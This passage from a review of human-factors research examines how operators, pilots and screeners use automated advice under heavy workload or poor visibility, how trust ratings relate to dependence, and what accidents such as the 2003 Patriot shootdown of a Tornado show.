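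*Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, September 2026) reports results from a very similar task in daylight and dim light. The 23 participants were right 93.84 percent of the time in daylight and 77.55 percent in dim light, and their average response time rose from 0.81 to 1.40 seconds. Because they had only 2.5 seconds to respond, people in the dim scene saw less and had less time left to reconsider.

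The September paper describes a marker over each object but does not mention an AI verdict, so its figures can be read in two ways. The first is to assume that the markers did carry verdicts and that 15 percent of these were wrong. Even if participants in daylight had made all their errors on objects with wrong markers, they would still have judged about 59 percent of those objects correctly. That is well above the 43.5 percent in the night scene of the earlier experiment, which would suggest that wrong markers did more harm in the dark.

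If the markers carried no verdict, the September figures show how well people do alone. From these figures, we can calculate how an ideal observer with the same eyesight would do with an AI that is right 85 percent of the time, assuming that its errors are independent and that targets are as common as non-targets. This observer would be right on about 84 percent of wrong markers in daylight, but only about 35 percent in dim light. By this standard, the participants' 43.5 percent is not low. Someone who sensibly uses an aid that is usually right can score below chance when it is wrong, because a wrong marker is evidence for the wrong answer.

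Neither calculation can replace a direct comparison of wrong markers in both kinds of light.

### A fast AI and a slow AI

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, May 2026) used the dim scene throughout and varied the AI instead. In some blocks, the AI gave its verdict immediately and was right 78 percent of the time. In others, it took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 percent of the time. The totals in the last column of the table are calculated from the other figures, except in the first row, where the AI's accuracy had to be estimated instead.

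| AI, all in dim light | AI right | People right when AI right | People right when AI wrong | People right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, 2025 experiment | about 85% | about 92% | 43.5% | 84.5% |
| Fast, 2026 experiment | 78% | 87.1% | 50.2% | about 79% |
| Slow, 2026 experiment | 90% | 90.3% | 61.1% | about 87% |

Baker and colleagues say that the fast AI caused "blind compliance", while the slow one caused hesitation and conflict. The figures don't support the first description, because people who complied blindly would have accepted every verdict. People using the fast AI accepted most of its correct verdicts, but they were right half the time when it was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so they must have rejected at least half of its wrong verdicts.

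The comparison also can't isolate the effect of speed, because the slower AI was more accurate. Its accuracy alone should have led people to give its advice more weight and so follow more of its errors, but they followed fewer. Something about the delay probably did reduce its influence.

That could have happened without any conflict between the AI's opinion and the person's own. In the September experiment, people in dim light took 1.40 seconds on average to answer, so many of the slow AI's verdicts may have arrived after people had made up their minds, or even after they had pressed the button. A verdict that comes too late can't mislead people or help them, so a delay would be a poor safeguard if it worked simply by making people miss good advice. With the slow AI, people were right about 87 percent of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone.

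It is also unclear whether the 2025 and May 2026 papers describe different people. In both, the researchers recruited 20 volunteers and excluded three, leaving 17 people, ten of them women, with a mean age of 24.2 (standard deviation 5.04). The ethics approval number is also the same. The May paper's methods section still mentions low- and high-workload blocks, although every block in that experiment was dim. The same volunteers may have taken part in both experiments, or the researchers may have carried over text from the first paper. Either way, we shouldn't count the two papers as independent evidence from 34 people.

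### Simulated teams and brain signals

Both papers emphasize how badly teams performed, but Baker and colleagues formed these teams afterward by combining the recorded answers of people who had worked alone, using every possible group of two, four, six and eight. In the 2025 paper, a majority vote among eight people was right 42.6 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. This fairly illustrates how an aid that misleads everyone in the same way can cancel the usual benefit of voting. Real teammates, however, might have argued with each other or divided up the work.

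The simulation also makes the results look more certain than they are. Its 11.7 million team decisions came from only about 5,100 individual answers, and any two eight-person teams shared nearly four members on average. The very small p-values mostly reflect this reuse of the same answers. In the May paper, teams of eight recovered to 100 percent accuracy when the slow AI was wrong, but the AI would have been wrong on only about 15 trials. If eight people answered independently and each was right 61 percent of the time, their majority vote would be right only about 73 percent of the time. The paper's 100 percent came from giving faster answers more weight. That method did badly on close votes in the September paper because the correct answers there tended to be slower.

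The researchers also recorded brain activity and trained a program to predict from it whether each answer would be right. In the 2025 paper, simulated teams that used these predictions were right 68.3 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. Baker and colleagues infer that people's brains had registered the object correctly even when they gave the AI's wrong answer. However, each person's program seems to have scored all of that person's trials, including those used to train it, which would inflate its accuracy. In the stricter September test, on people the program had not been trained on, it was right 61.4 percent of the time in dim light. Calling every answer correct would have been right about 78 percent of the time. Weighting votes by people's stated confidence worked better, though that confidence was available only after they had answered.

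### Sonar operators

Naval operators search sonar scans of the seabed for mines and other threats. These scans are hard to read in any light because the threats show up as small shapes among rocks, sand ripples and debris. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested whether cues help with this task, using 36 military personnel trained in it. In some sessions, a dashed circle marked possible targets, and the operator accepted or rejected each one. The aid missed some targets and marked some harmless objects at rates meant to match real systems, though the researchers kept the exact rates secret.

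Cueing did not help. When operators were alert, they found 79.4 percent of the main targets with cues and 78.7 percent without. Their false alarm rates were also similar, at 82 and 80 percent. Those rates look high because the researchers counted a correct rejection only when an operator correctly labelled another type of target or turned down a wrong cue, not when an operator correctly ignored empty seabed.

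Each scan contained only five main targets, so each one changed an operator's hit rate by 20 percentage points. Even so, the data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about five to one. One possible reason is that the operators were already skilled at the task. Another is that real software of this kind searches the same sonar picture as the operator, so it adds less new information than a separate sensor would.

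The operators stayed awake for more than 24 hours and did further cued sessions after midnight and the next morning. They accepted 26.8 percent of wrong cues when alert, 21.2 percent after midnight and 23.1 percent in the morning. Smith and colleagues conclude that fatigue did not change misuse (accepting wrong cues), but their data fitted "change" and "no change" about equally well. There was no sign that tired operators accepted more wrong cues. The evidence on disuse (rejecting correct cues) was firmer. Operators rejected about a fifth of correct cues throughout, and the data favoured "no change" by nearly ten to one.

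Operators also had more practice by the time they were tired, which may have offset some of the effects of fatigue. They finished the last session in 73 minutes on average, compared with 103 minutes for the cued session when they were alert. They did no uncued sessions when tired, so we can't tell from this study whether cues protected them. Smith and colleagues doubt it, because operators in their earlier study also kept up their performance without cues. However, tired operators became more confident in their false alarms, which matters because the navy uses confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate.

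Each scan also contained five targets of other types, which operators were supposed to report but the aid was not designed to mark. Smith and colleagues left these targets out of the hit rate, so we don't know whether the aid's cues distracted operators and made them miss more of them.

### Trained and untrained eyes

How much an operator can see in an image depends partly on the operator's skill. In the airport baggage experiment, novices struggled to recognise guns and knives in X-ray images that certified screeners read easily, and only the novices clearly benefited from the aid.

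*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that experienced screeners followed an automated aid's advice more often than novices did. When the aid indicated a weapon, the screeners reported one 76 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the novices. The aid was always right when it indicated that a bag was safe, and in those cases the screeners agreed with it 96 percent of the time and the novices 88 percent. The two groups gave the aid similar trust ratings. The researchers suggest that experience made the screeners better at judging how reliable the aid was.

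A simpler explanation is that "compliance" here meant giving the same answer as the aid. A screener who ignored the aid but spotted the weapon it had flagged would still count as complying. The published scores imply that, with the aid, screeners reported a weapon in about 84 percent of the bags that contained one, and novices in about 67 percent. If both groups had reached those scores while ignoring the aid, their compliance would have been roughly 69 and 57 percent, assuming the aid's two kinds of error were equally common. Most of the gap between the groups could therefore come from what they saw in the images.

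One of those errors was a false alarm. The other was a miscue, in which the aid marked a harmless object in a bag that had a weapon somewhere else. Participants could then correctly say that the bag was not safe, but for the wrong reason. This may have happened fairly often. With the aid, novices reported a weapon in about 67 percent of the bags that had one, but marked the weapon itself in only 57 percent. Without the aid, the figures were about 48 and 42 percent. Among the screeners, the gap grew from about 2 percentage points without the aid to 6 with it. These are rough estimates from groups of 15, but they suggest that the aid sometimes led even experts to the wrong object, and the usual accuracy score counted those answers as correct.

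## How do pilots use guidance when they cannot see outside?

A helicopter landing on loose, dry ground can blow up so much dust that the pilot loses sight of the landing site seconds before touchdown. Pilots call this a brownout, or a whiteout if the rotor blows up snow. Fog, cloud and starless nights can also hide the view. The pilot then has to keep the aircraft level, on course and clear of obstacles with little to look at except displays. In simulators, good displays make this easier and often make the flying more accurate. Researchers know much less about what pilots do when a display's guidance is wrong, because most trials have used only correct guidance.

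### What dust and fog take away

In clear air, helicopter pilots fly mainly by looking outside. The horizon shows whether the aircraft is level, and the texture of the ground and the way it moves past show height, speed and drift. Pilots can correct drift as soon as it begins, and they need the instruments mainly to confirm what they see.

A pilot who cannot see outside can become disoriented. The inner ear detects changes in motion but is poor at detecting steady motion, so the pilot may not feel a slow roll or a sideways drift. Blowing dust can also make a stationary helicopter seem to move. A pilot who trusts that impression may tilt the aircraft to compensate and cause it to drift.

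When pilots cannot see outside, their instruments still give correct readings, but they have to find each one, read it and combine it with the others. They respond to a drift after a reading changes instead of anticipating it, so corrections come later and often have to be larger. This raises workload even if the pilots have no more tasks than before. It matters most near the ground, where there is little room for error. Many helicopters also land in places that have no radio beams to guide them.

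Poor visibility also hides obstacles. Wires are a particular danger because they are almost invisible. *Pilot Cueing for 360° Obstacle Awareness During DVE Missions* (Feltman, St. Onge and colleagues, 2020) reports that the US Army had 34 helicopter wire-strike accidents between 1994 and 2003, which killed seven people.

### From symbols to automatic control

The simplest aids put information where the pilot is already looking. Pilots have to look down to read a display on the instrument panel, but a head-up display shows figures such as height and speed on glass in their forward view, and a helmet-mounted display keeps the figures in view wherever they turn their heads. Some symbols also line up with the world outside. A grid can appear to lie on the landing site even when dust hides the ground, and a series of boxes, which pilots call a "highway in the sky", can mark the route.

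Sensor images replace part of the missing view. A heat-sensing camera works in the dark. A range-gated camera, designed for fog, sends out pulses of light and opens its shutter only when reflections arrive from a chosen distance. This keeps out most of the light that nearer droplets scatter back.

Sound and touch can warn of things outside the pilot's field of view. In the system that Feltman and colleagues tested in 2020, a simulated radar searched all around the helicopter and software picked out the two most urgent obstacles. A diamond on the display marked the most urgent one and turned from yellow to red as the threat grew. The pilot also heard a sound from the obstacle's direction, and a belt vibrated on the matching side of the body. In general, the symbols appeared no later than the sounds, and the sounds no later than the vibrations. The sound for a power line began 154 feet away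 at very low speeds, and 12.5 seconds away at speeds above 7.3 knots. (At 7.3 knots, a helicopter covers 154 feet in 12.5 seconds.)

Automatic flight control takes over some of the flying. Kalra and Maibach tested it in *Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Automatic Flight Control Modes* with five pilots, who had to hover for 30 seconds beside a drifting, rolling container ship in fog that cut visibility to 80 metres. In the basic mode, the control stick set the helicopter's tilt, and the pilot had to judge how that would change its speed and position. In the advanced modes, the stick set the helicopter's speed relative to the ship. If the pilot let go, the helicopter matched the ship's movement, and it could also hold a fixed position beside the ship. Pilots who flew operationally reported more spare capacity, a lower workload and better awareness of the situation with the automatic modes. These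 modes depended on position and speed data from the ship, so wrong data could have made the helicopter hold steady in the wrong position.

Only some of these aids give automated advice. A height reading leaves the pilot to decide what to do, whereas a box in the sky shows a recommended path, and a pilot who flies through it complies with that advice. Pilots may also rely on obstacle warnings, in the narrow sense, by assuming the way is clear when their belt is not vibrating.

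### Fuller guidance in a brownout

In *Integrated Cueing Environment*, Feltman, Curry and colleagues (2018) compared two sets of cues in a Black Hawk simulator. Eight pilots each flew eight missions at night in heavy dust. The fuller set marked the route with boxes and gave continuous guidance on height and speed during the approach. The sparser set marked the route with arrows on the ground, which did not show how high to fly. Both sets included sounds and vibrations.

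Pilots flew much more accurately with the fuller set. On a leg over mountains, they typically strayed from the planned height by about 46 feet with the fuller set and 213 feet with the sparser one, and strayed sideways by about 38 and 121 feet. They also landed closer to the target and with less sideways drift. They rated their workload significantly lower during the approach and hover, but not during takeoff. Eye tracking suggests they were more accurate partly because they spent less time looking away from the center of the display to check their height. Between landing sites, this took about 2 percent of their time with the fuller set and 10 percent with the sparser one.

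Eight of the 11 crashes happened with the sparser set, which is weak evidence that it was more dangerous. If crashes were equally likely with either set, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance nearly a quarter of the time. One pilot also had five of the crashes.

Feltman and colleagues measured accuracy by how far pilots strayed from the path and speed that the guidance called for, so a pilot who followed the guidance closely scored well by definition. This is a fair measure of good flying when the guidance is right, but a pilot who followed a wrong path just as closely would get the same score.

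The 2018 trial also compared standard flight controls with an advanced system that could control height automatically during the approach. Automatic control helped most when the guidance was poor. In one hover with the sparser cues, pilots strayed from the correct height by about 2 feet with the advanced system and 7 feet with the standard one. With the fuller cues, there was no significant difference. Recordings of brain activity suggested that pilots worked slightly harder with the advanced system during some approaches, although their own workload ratings did not differ. The researchers think the extra effort was because the system was new to the pilots.

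The results of the 2020 obstacle trial were less clear. Ten pilots flew with a baseline display or with various combinations of added visual, sound and touch cues. During takeoff, pilots with all the cues seemed to spend less time close to obstacles, but they had flown different routes with different sets of cues. Pilots flew five routes both with all the cues and with the baseline display, and did better with all the cues on only one of them. Feltman and colleagues concluded that extra cues seemed to improve performance and reduce workload, but could not be sure.

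In *Operator State Monitoring for Workload Prediction and Management*, Godfroy-Cooper, Miller and colleagues designed a simulation that could separate the effects of obstacle cues and automatic flight. Five Army test pilots flew medical evacuation missions with each aid switched on or off. The preliminary analyses mainly checked whether the researchers had succeeded in varying workload and could measure it during flight.

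Visibility was always poor in both this simulation and the 2018 trial. The two studies can therefore show which aids work better in those conditions, but not whether pilots follow guidance more when they cannot see outside. To test that, researchers also need flights in clear air for comparison.

### Following a boat without a horizon

In *Helicopter Pilot Performance and Workload in a Following Task*, Ledegang, van der Burg and colleagues (2024) had sixteen Dutch military pilots follow a fast boat at low height over a simulated sea in strong wind. Each pilot flew in clear air and in fog that hid the horizon, with and without a helmet-mounted display. The boat sometimes stopped or turned sharply towards the helicopter without warning.

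In fog, pilots reported putting in 27 percent more effort overall, and 42 percent more to keep the helicopter's height, speed and other readings stable. They flew 10 to 26 percent closer to the boat, depending on what it was doing. The researchers assume the pilots did so to keep it in sight. Being closer left them less time to react when the boat changed course, so they had to maneuver more sharply. On 9 of the 64 flights, the helicopter descended faster than 1,200 feet per minute, which was unsafe at that height, and most of these descents happened in fog. A helicopter that descends too fast with little forward speed can sink into its own downwash and suddenly lose lift.

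The helmet display made the task feel easier but hardly improved the flying. Pilots said they needed 27 percent less effort to keep the readings stable, and they found flying in fog with the display about as difficult as flying in clear air without it. During the boat's sharp turn, they kept the boat at the required angle 85 percent of the time with the display and 78 percent without it. The display helped about as much in clear air as in fog, so the experiment does not show that pilots gain more from it when they cannot see the horizon.

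*Head-up displays assist helicopter pilots landing in degraded visual environments* (Roberts, Harvey and colleagues, 2018) describes a smaller experiment with more encouraging results in poor visibility. Six qualified pilots flew in clear and poor visibility, with and without a head-up display. In poor visibility, the display reduced the pilots' workload, and they rated their own awareness higher when using it. Measurements of their flying gave only preliminary evidence that the display changed how they flew.

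### What pilots stop noticing

Pilots who can read their height without looking down can spend more time watching what is happening outside, but they may not do so. With the helmet display, Ledegang's pilots checked the cockpit instruments about once every 30 seconds instead of once every 5. The researchers concluded that the display let pilots pay more attention to the outside world. But they tracked where pilots pointed their heads, and head direction doesn't show whether a pilot was watching the boat or reading the symbols in front of it.

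The pilots' own estimates suggest that fog shifted their attention towards the display's symbols. When flying with the display in clear air, they estimated that they gave 58 percent of their attention to the outside view and 35 percent to the display. In fog, their estimates were 43 percent and 49 percent. This shift may have been sensible, since there was less to see outside, but it also left them less likely to notice anything the symbols did not show.

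Landing in poor visibility can itself make pilots miss things. In *Narrowing of Attention and Functional Field of View for Helicopter Pilots* (Geeseman, 2016), pilots identified visual cues that appeared on the windscreen while they landed a simulated CH-53, a large transport helicopter. When visibility was poor, they were less sensitive to the cues and slower to respond. If the cues stayed as visible as before, this was probably because landing took up more of the pilots' attention. People with several tasks can similarly neglect the least important one. The study does not show that guidance symbols caused the loss.

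Comments from the 2018 Army trial suggest that symbols can add to the problem by drawing pilots' attention away from the image behind them. The pilots saw the symbols over a simulated heat-camera image, and one said of the image, "I found myself ignoring it in favor of the symbology." Another felt that the brain faded out the image, almost as if the ground were not there. Others said they looked beyond the symbols more as they got used to them, so some of the neglect may have come from inexperience. The pilots had only about three hours of simulator training on each set of symbols before the test flights.

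The sensor image can provide an independent check on the symbols. Dust cannot blur a route that software draws from stored maps, but those maps may be missing a new mast that a heat camera might show. A pilot who attends only to the boxes may miss the mast even if the camera shows it, much as people in the target-detection experiments overlooked objects that the cues did not mark.

### When the guidance is wrong

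The trials by the US Army, Ledegang, Roberts, and Kalra and Maibach did not deliberately give pilots wrong guidance, so they can show whether correct guidance helps but not how readily pilots would reject wrong guidance. This is a serious gap because sensors fail in flight, as the speed sensors on Air France 447 did before it crashed in 2009.

According to comments from the 2018 trial, at least one pilot distrusted the automatic descent and overrode it in the last few feet, for fear of touching down while drifting sideways. Another pilot put the vibrating belt on upside down, which would have swapped the left and right cues, and noticed only after looking down and seeing the insignia the wrong way up. These few comments show that pilots sometimes question guidance, but not how often they would catch an error while flying.

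Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, did test flawed guidance, in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Eight pilots flew between waypoints with a visibility of 1,500 metres and had to avoid areas of bad weather. They could see these areas on a map but not through the window. Each pilot used three versions of the map:

- **Plain map:** the weather, the waypoints and the direct route between them.
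- **Advice display:** the same map with a recommended route, which was the shortest safe one with no more than one turn.
- **Constraint display:** the same map with every safe turning point highlighted, and ellipses showing how much distance a turn would add. The pilot chose the route.

An advice display shows the pilot what to do, while a constraint display shows the limits of safe action. Friesen and colleagues tested both in two situations that the route software could not handle properly. In one, the shortest route ran through a gap between two weather areas and needed two turns, so the software recommended a longer way around. In the other, the software did not account for a new weather area that appeared on the map, so the recommended route ran straight through bad weather and some turning points marked as safe were no longer safe.

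| Situation | Best route chosen, plain map | Best route chosen, advice display | Best route chosen, constraint display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter route through a gap | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New weather area | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

No pilot followed the advice into the new area of bad weather, but half still went around it on the side the advice had suggested, which was now the longer way. Friesen and colleagues suggest that the wrong route, still visible on the map, gave pilots a convenient starting point for finding another. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between displays was significant in the gap situation but not in this one.

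Pilots were therefore worst at improving on advice that was safe but inefficient. They can see that a line through bad weather is wrong, but a longer route around it looks reasonable unless they search for a better one. The same pilots found the gap every time with the plain map, and their workload ratings did not differ significantly between displays. This makes it less likely that they took the longer route because searching would have taken more effort than it saved, which might be a sensible choice for a busy pilot.

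Longer routes also used more fuel. After the new weather area appeared, three of the seven pilots with the advice display, all of whom had taken the longer route, wrongly expected to have enough fuel to finish that leg. One pilot with the constraint display and none with the plain map made the same mistake, but these numbers are too small to establish a difference. On the course without new weather, the advice seemed to help pilots judge their fuel. Pilots overestimated their chance of finishing the whole course four times with the plain map, five times with the constraint display and never with the advice display.

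The experiment gives stronger evidence against the advice display than for the constraint display. Pilots chose the best route 14 times out of 16 with the constraint display, but they did just as well with the plain map. They found the constraint display hard to learn and said it required too much work. They preferred the advice display, even when its advice was wrong.

We can't assume that a constraint display would work better in a brownout. Friesen's pilots were choosing a route, but a pilot landing in dust has to correct the helicopter's movement from second to second. In the 2018 Army trial, detailed guidance on what to do greatly improved accuracy. Such guidance might also lead to larger errors if it were wrong, but nobody tested that.

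Visibility in the Delft experiment changed only when a pilot flew into bad weather, so the experiment cannot show whether the pilots would have followed less of the flawed advice in clear air. They could also catch the most dangerous error by checking the map, which showed the new weather correctly. In a brownout, a pilot whose display leaves out a wire may have no other way to detect it.

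## Do trust ratings predict what operators do under load?

Trust ratings only weakly predict how much people depend on automation. Most of the evidence comes from the pooled results of experiments that did not vary workload. Few researchers have measured both trust and behaviour while people were busy. In experiments that did vary workload, trust sometimes fell, sometimes rose and sometimes stayed the same.

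### Seventeen aviators with four tasks

Ranes and colleagues compared trust ratings with behaviour among 17 US Army aviators, who each completed four five-minute trials on a computer simulation. In every trial, they had to keep a target centred with a joystick, manage fuel, respond to radio messages and watch system gauges. They could hand any of these tasks to automation at any time. When their performance on a task dropped too low, the simulation displayed a suggestion to hand it over. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent in the other two.

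Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust technology. After each trial, they filled in a 12-item checklist about their trust in the automation they had just used. Aviators with more general trust also reported more trust in this automation. But neither questionnaire predicted whether aviators switched automation on after a prompt (compliance) or without one (delegation), or how long they kept it on (reliance). No p-value was below 0.38. This doesn't rule out a moderate link, because a simple correlation among 17 people has to reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant.

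The aviators also used the 70 percent and 90 percent reliable automation about equally. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both seemed good enough. The aviators may also not have noticed the difference. The researchers lowered reliability by changing how quickly the automation responded and how closely it kept to its targets, which could be hard to detect in five minutes.

Other experiments with several tasks found mixed effects of reliability. In *Effects of Automation Reliability and Trust on System Monitoring Performance* (2018), people completed three half-hour trials with automation that was either 50 or 90 percent reliable. They monitored the system less well when the automation was more reliable, but their trust seemed to have little effect. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays that were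 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. They looked at all three about equally and caught failures about equally well on each, but they were worse at catching them when the workload was high.

The type of task better predicted when the aviators delegated. Judging from the published counts, they handed over fuel management without a prompt in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but radio messages in only 25 and gauge monitoring in 24. Fuel and tracking need continual adjustment, so automating them probably saved the most effort.

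Workload predicted compliance, with workload ratings averaging 20.8 where aviators had followed a prompt and 15.9 where they had not. Ranes and colleagues interpret following prompts under heavy workload as a practical way to save attention, but the study can't show that workload caused compliance. Each trial mixed easier and harder periods in one of two sequences, so the researchers never compared an easy trial with a hard one. Prompts also appeared when performance dropped. If the analysis counted tasks without a prompt as "not followed", heavy workload would have increased measured compliance by triggering more prompts. Following a prompt could also have raised the workload, because the aviator then had automation to supervise.

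Workload ratings were no lower when aviators used the automation for longer. The researchers think this is because the aviators kept monitoring it. Alternatively, the aviators may have switched it on when they were already busiest, which would hide any reduction in workload.

Aviators who switched automation on without a prompt tended to keep it on for more of the trial than those who responded to one. Ranes and colleagues attribute this to a sense of control. But aviators who waited until their performance dropped also had less of the five-minute trial left.

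### Trust when another task gets harder

Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) varied workload directly in *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace*. Participants tracked a moving target by hand while an alert that was 70 percent reliable helped them monitor gauges. When the tracking was harder, they looked at the gauges less and trusted the alert less.

If trust controlled checking, people who trusted the alert less should have looked at the gauges more. The simplest explanation for why they did not is that tracking took up the time they needed. In the first of two experiments, a statistical analysis suggested that harder tracking reduced trust, and that lower trust in turn reduced looking. The second experiment did not replicate this. Looking less could also have reduced trust, because people who seldom look at a system see less of what it gets right.

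*Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk* (Sato, Yamani and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people respond differently when they have something to lose. The researchers told half of their 40 participants that poor performance would mean repeating the experiment, a threat they did not carry out. Everyone did one 20-minute trial with easy tracking and one with hard tracking. Each trial had 20 alerts, 6 of them false alarms.

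Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, added a fuel task and varied the importance of tracking by asking half the participants to track better than they had in practice and the other half to let their tracking get worse. They analysed data from 34 people.

Both experiments used a questionnaire with separate parts on what the automation does, how it works and why its designers built it. The table gives average scores for the first part, which has five questions and a maximum score of 60.

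| Experiment | Instruction | Trust, easy tracking | Trust, hard tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues, 2019 | No threat | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Sato and colleagues, 2019 | Poor performance means repeating the experiment | 45.2 | 48.5 |
| Sato and colleagues, 2022 | Let tracking get worse | 45.5 | 40.4 |
| Sato and colleagues, 2022 | Put tracking first | 42.8 | 42.8 |

The 2019 data favoured, by nearly five to one, the idea that the threat changed how harder tracking affected trust. But the evidence for each change on its own was weak. Under threat, the data favoured a rise in trust by less than two to one, and without the threat they slightly favoured no change. Participants also rated the two levels of tracking as about equally demanding (49.8 and 51.7 on a scale from 6 to 126). The experiment is therefore poor evidence for the claim in its title about high workload.

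Later papers have cited this result in incompatible ways. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) cites it as evidence that trust increases with task difficulty, without mentioning risk. Sato and colleagues (2022) cite it as showing that workload reduces trust only when people perceive high risk, which is the reverse of the published scores.

In the 2022 experiment, participants rated their workload higher when tracking was harder, at an average of 77 compared with 66. They also spent less of their time looking at the gauges (11 percent compared with 13), took about half a second longer to respond to true alerts, and made more errors on them (9 percent compared with 6). Trust fell only among participants who had been asked to let their tracking get worse. Sato and colleagues had predicted that it would fall among those who put tracking first instead.

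The results also don't fit well with the idea that people lose trust because they look at the system less. Participants who put tracking first spent 10 percent of their time on the gauges, compared with 14 percent for the other group, but overall trust didn't clearly differ between the groups.

Everyone in the 2022 experiment also filled in the checklist that the Army aviators used. The checklist showed no clear effect of workload, even though the same people had just answered the other questionnaire about the same alert. A study's conclusion about workload and trust may therefore depend on which questionnaire it uses. The Army study might have found a link between trust ratings and behaviour with a different questionnaire, but nobody has tested this.

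These alerts were also wrong far more often than many real systems would be. In *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, Yamani (2025) calls the error rates of about 30 percent in previous experiments unrealistically high. An operator whose alert almost never fails may have little reason to revise their trust in it when another task gets harder.

### How weak the link is across experiments

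*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed experiments that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it. On average, the correlation between the two across people was quite low, and Pharmer and colleagues, who include Wickens, describe it as not significant. Pharmer and colleagues also found fairly low correlations in their own ship experiments.

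An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, lists 25 correlations between trust and compliance, reliance or use, some of them from the same participants. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, with a weighted average of 0.15. The highest came from an experiment with only six people.

A correlation of 0.15 means that differences in trust account for about 2 percent of the variation in dependence. If both follow a normal distribution, about 55 percent of people with above-average trust would also show above-average dependence, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. A study would need about 350 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a weak correlation. A study with 17 would detect it less than one time in ten, so the Army study would probably have found no link whether the true correlation was zero or 0.15.

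The true correlation between trust and dependence could be stronger than the measured 0.15. People's trust changes during a task, but researchers often ask about it only once, at the end. Any mismatch between that answer and what people felt when they made their decisions pulls the measured correlation towards zero. Even if the true correlation is stronger, the ratings are no more useful for predicting behaviour, because predictions have to use the same imprecise answers.

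Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability increased both trust and dependence, but its effect on trust was more than twice as large. If an improvement to the drone operator's marking software raised trust by one standard deviation, dependence might rise by less than half a standard deviation. A designer who looked only at the ratings would greatly overestimate the change in operators' behaviour.

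The comparison uses standardised effects, which divide each change by the spread in that measure. The effect on dependence may therefore look smaller than the effect on trust partly because dependence varies more between people. Both measures still generally moved in the same direction when reliability changed, so a rise in trust after an aid improves is some evidence that dependence has also risen, but does not show by how much.

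Changes in workload produced a less consistent pattern. Patton found only four relevant studies and excluded one because it had failed to vary workload. In one of the other three, people reported more trust and complied more at high workload, but relied on the automation most at low workload. In another, trust and reliance did not change, although people looked at the automated task less. In the third, the experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues, trust fell and people looked at the automated task less.

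Patton suggests that eye movements may be the best behavioural measure of trust, because people who trusted automation more tended to monitor it less. The average correlation was −0.31, but it came from only two studies, with 35 and 6 participants. This measure could also fail under load. Karpinsky and colleagues found that participants under load looked at the gauges less but also trusted the alert less, so a researcher relying on eye movements would wrongly conclude that they trusted it more.

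### Following advice without trusting it

A person with no spare capacity may follow advice they distrust because they have no better option. Suppose the drone operator thinks the marking software is right only 65 percent of the time and would give it a low trust rating. During a quiet period, the operator zooms in before reporting a target. When several gauges need attention at once, the operator has time only to glance at the picture and expects to be right 55 percent of the time when judging from a glance. Following the software is then the better choice, even though the operator still distrusts it.

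A colleague who thinks the software is right 95 percent of the time would also follow it when busy. Only in the quiet period do the two behave differently, because the sceptic zooms in and the colleague doesn't. If this is common, heavy workload should weaken the link between trust and behaviour. Patton similarly argues that an overloaded operator is almost forced to depend on automation to keep performing acceptably, but could not test this because too few studies reported how trust and dependence were related at different workloads.

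Workload could also make both operators ignore the software if neither had time to respond to it. So even if we know that workload weakens the link between trust ratings and behavior, we can't infer whether people will follow more advice or less.

Trust can still affect how hard the work feels. Patton points out that someone who has to depend on a system they distrust may feel more stress and keep checking it, which takes attention away from other tasks. Two operators could therefore accept the same number of markers, while the one who distrusts the system finds the job much harder and neglects the gauges.

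### When a study reports only questionnaires

A study that measures only trust can't show whether people under load follow more advice, or more wrong advice. If pilots rate a landing display as more trustworthy in fog than in clear air, they might follow its guidance more closely in fog, or they might follow it equally closely in both and appreciate it more when they can't see the ground. Even if they did follow it more closely, the ratings would not show whether they could still reject a wrong instruction.

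Trust ratings can also change less than performance does, as they did among the soldiers using augmented reality. A designer who relied on the ratings could miss a serious problem.

Inferring trust from behaviour is just as risky. Patton lists several studies that treat dependence as a measure of trust. If people accept more recommendations under time pressure, such a study would report that time pressure increases trust, even if people accepted them only because they had no time to check. A designer might then try to make operators more sceptical instead of giving them the time they need.

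## What do accidents show about advice under load and with failed sensing?

Accident investigations describe how people use automated advice when lives are at stake, which few experiments can do. During the Iraq war in 2003, a Patriot missile crew shot down a friendly aircraft over Kuwait after their system labelled it a missile. In 2002, an airliner crew over Überlingen, Germany, rejected correct advice from a collision-avoidance system. On Air France 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, and guidance on the pilots' displays disappeared and returned several times. All three crews had little time and poor evidence, but not all of them erred by relying too much on automation.

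### A friendly aircraft labelled as a missile

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can launch missiles at them. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a British Tornado began descending towards its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings. The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

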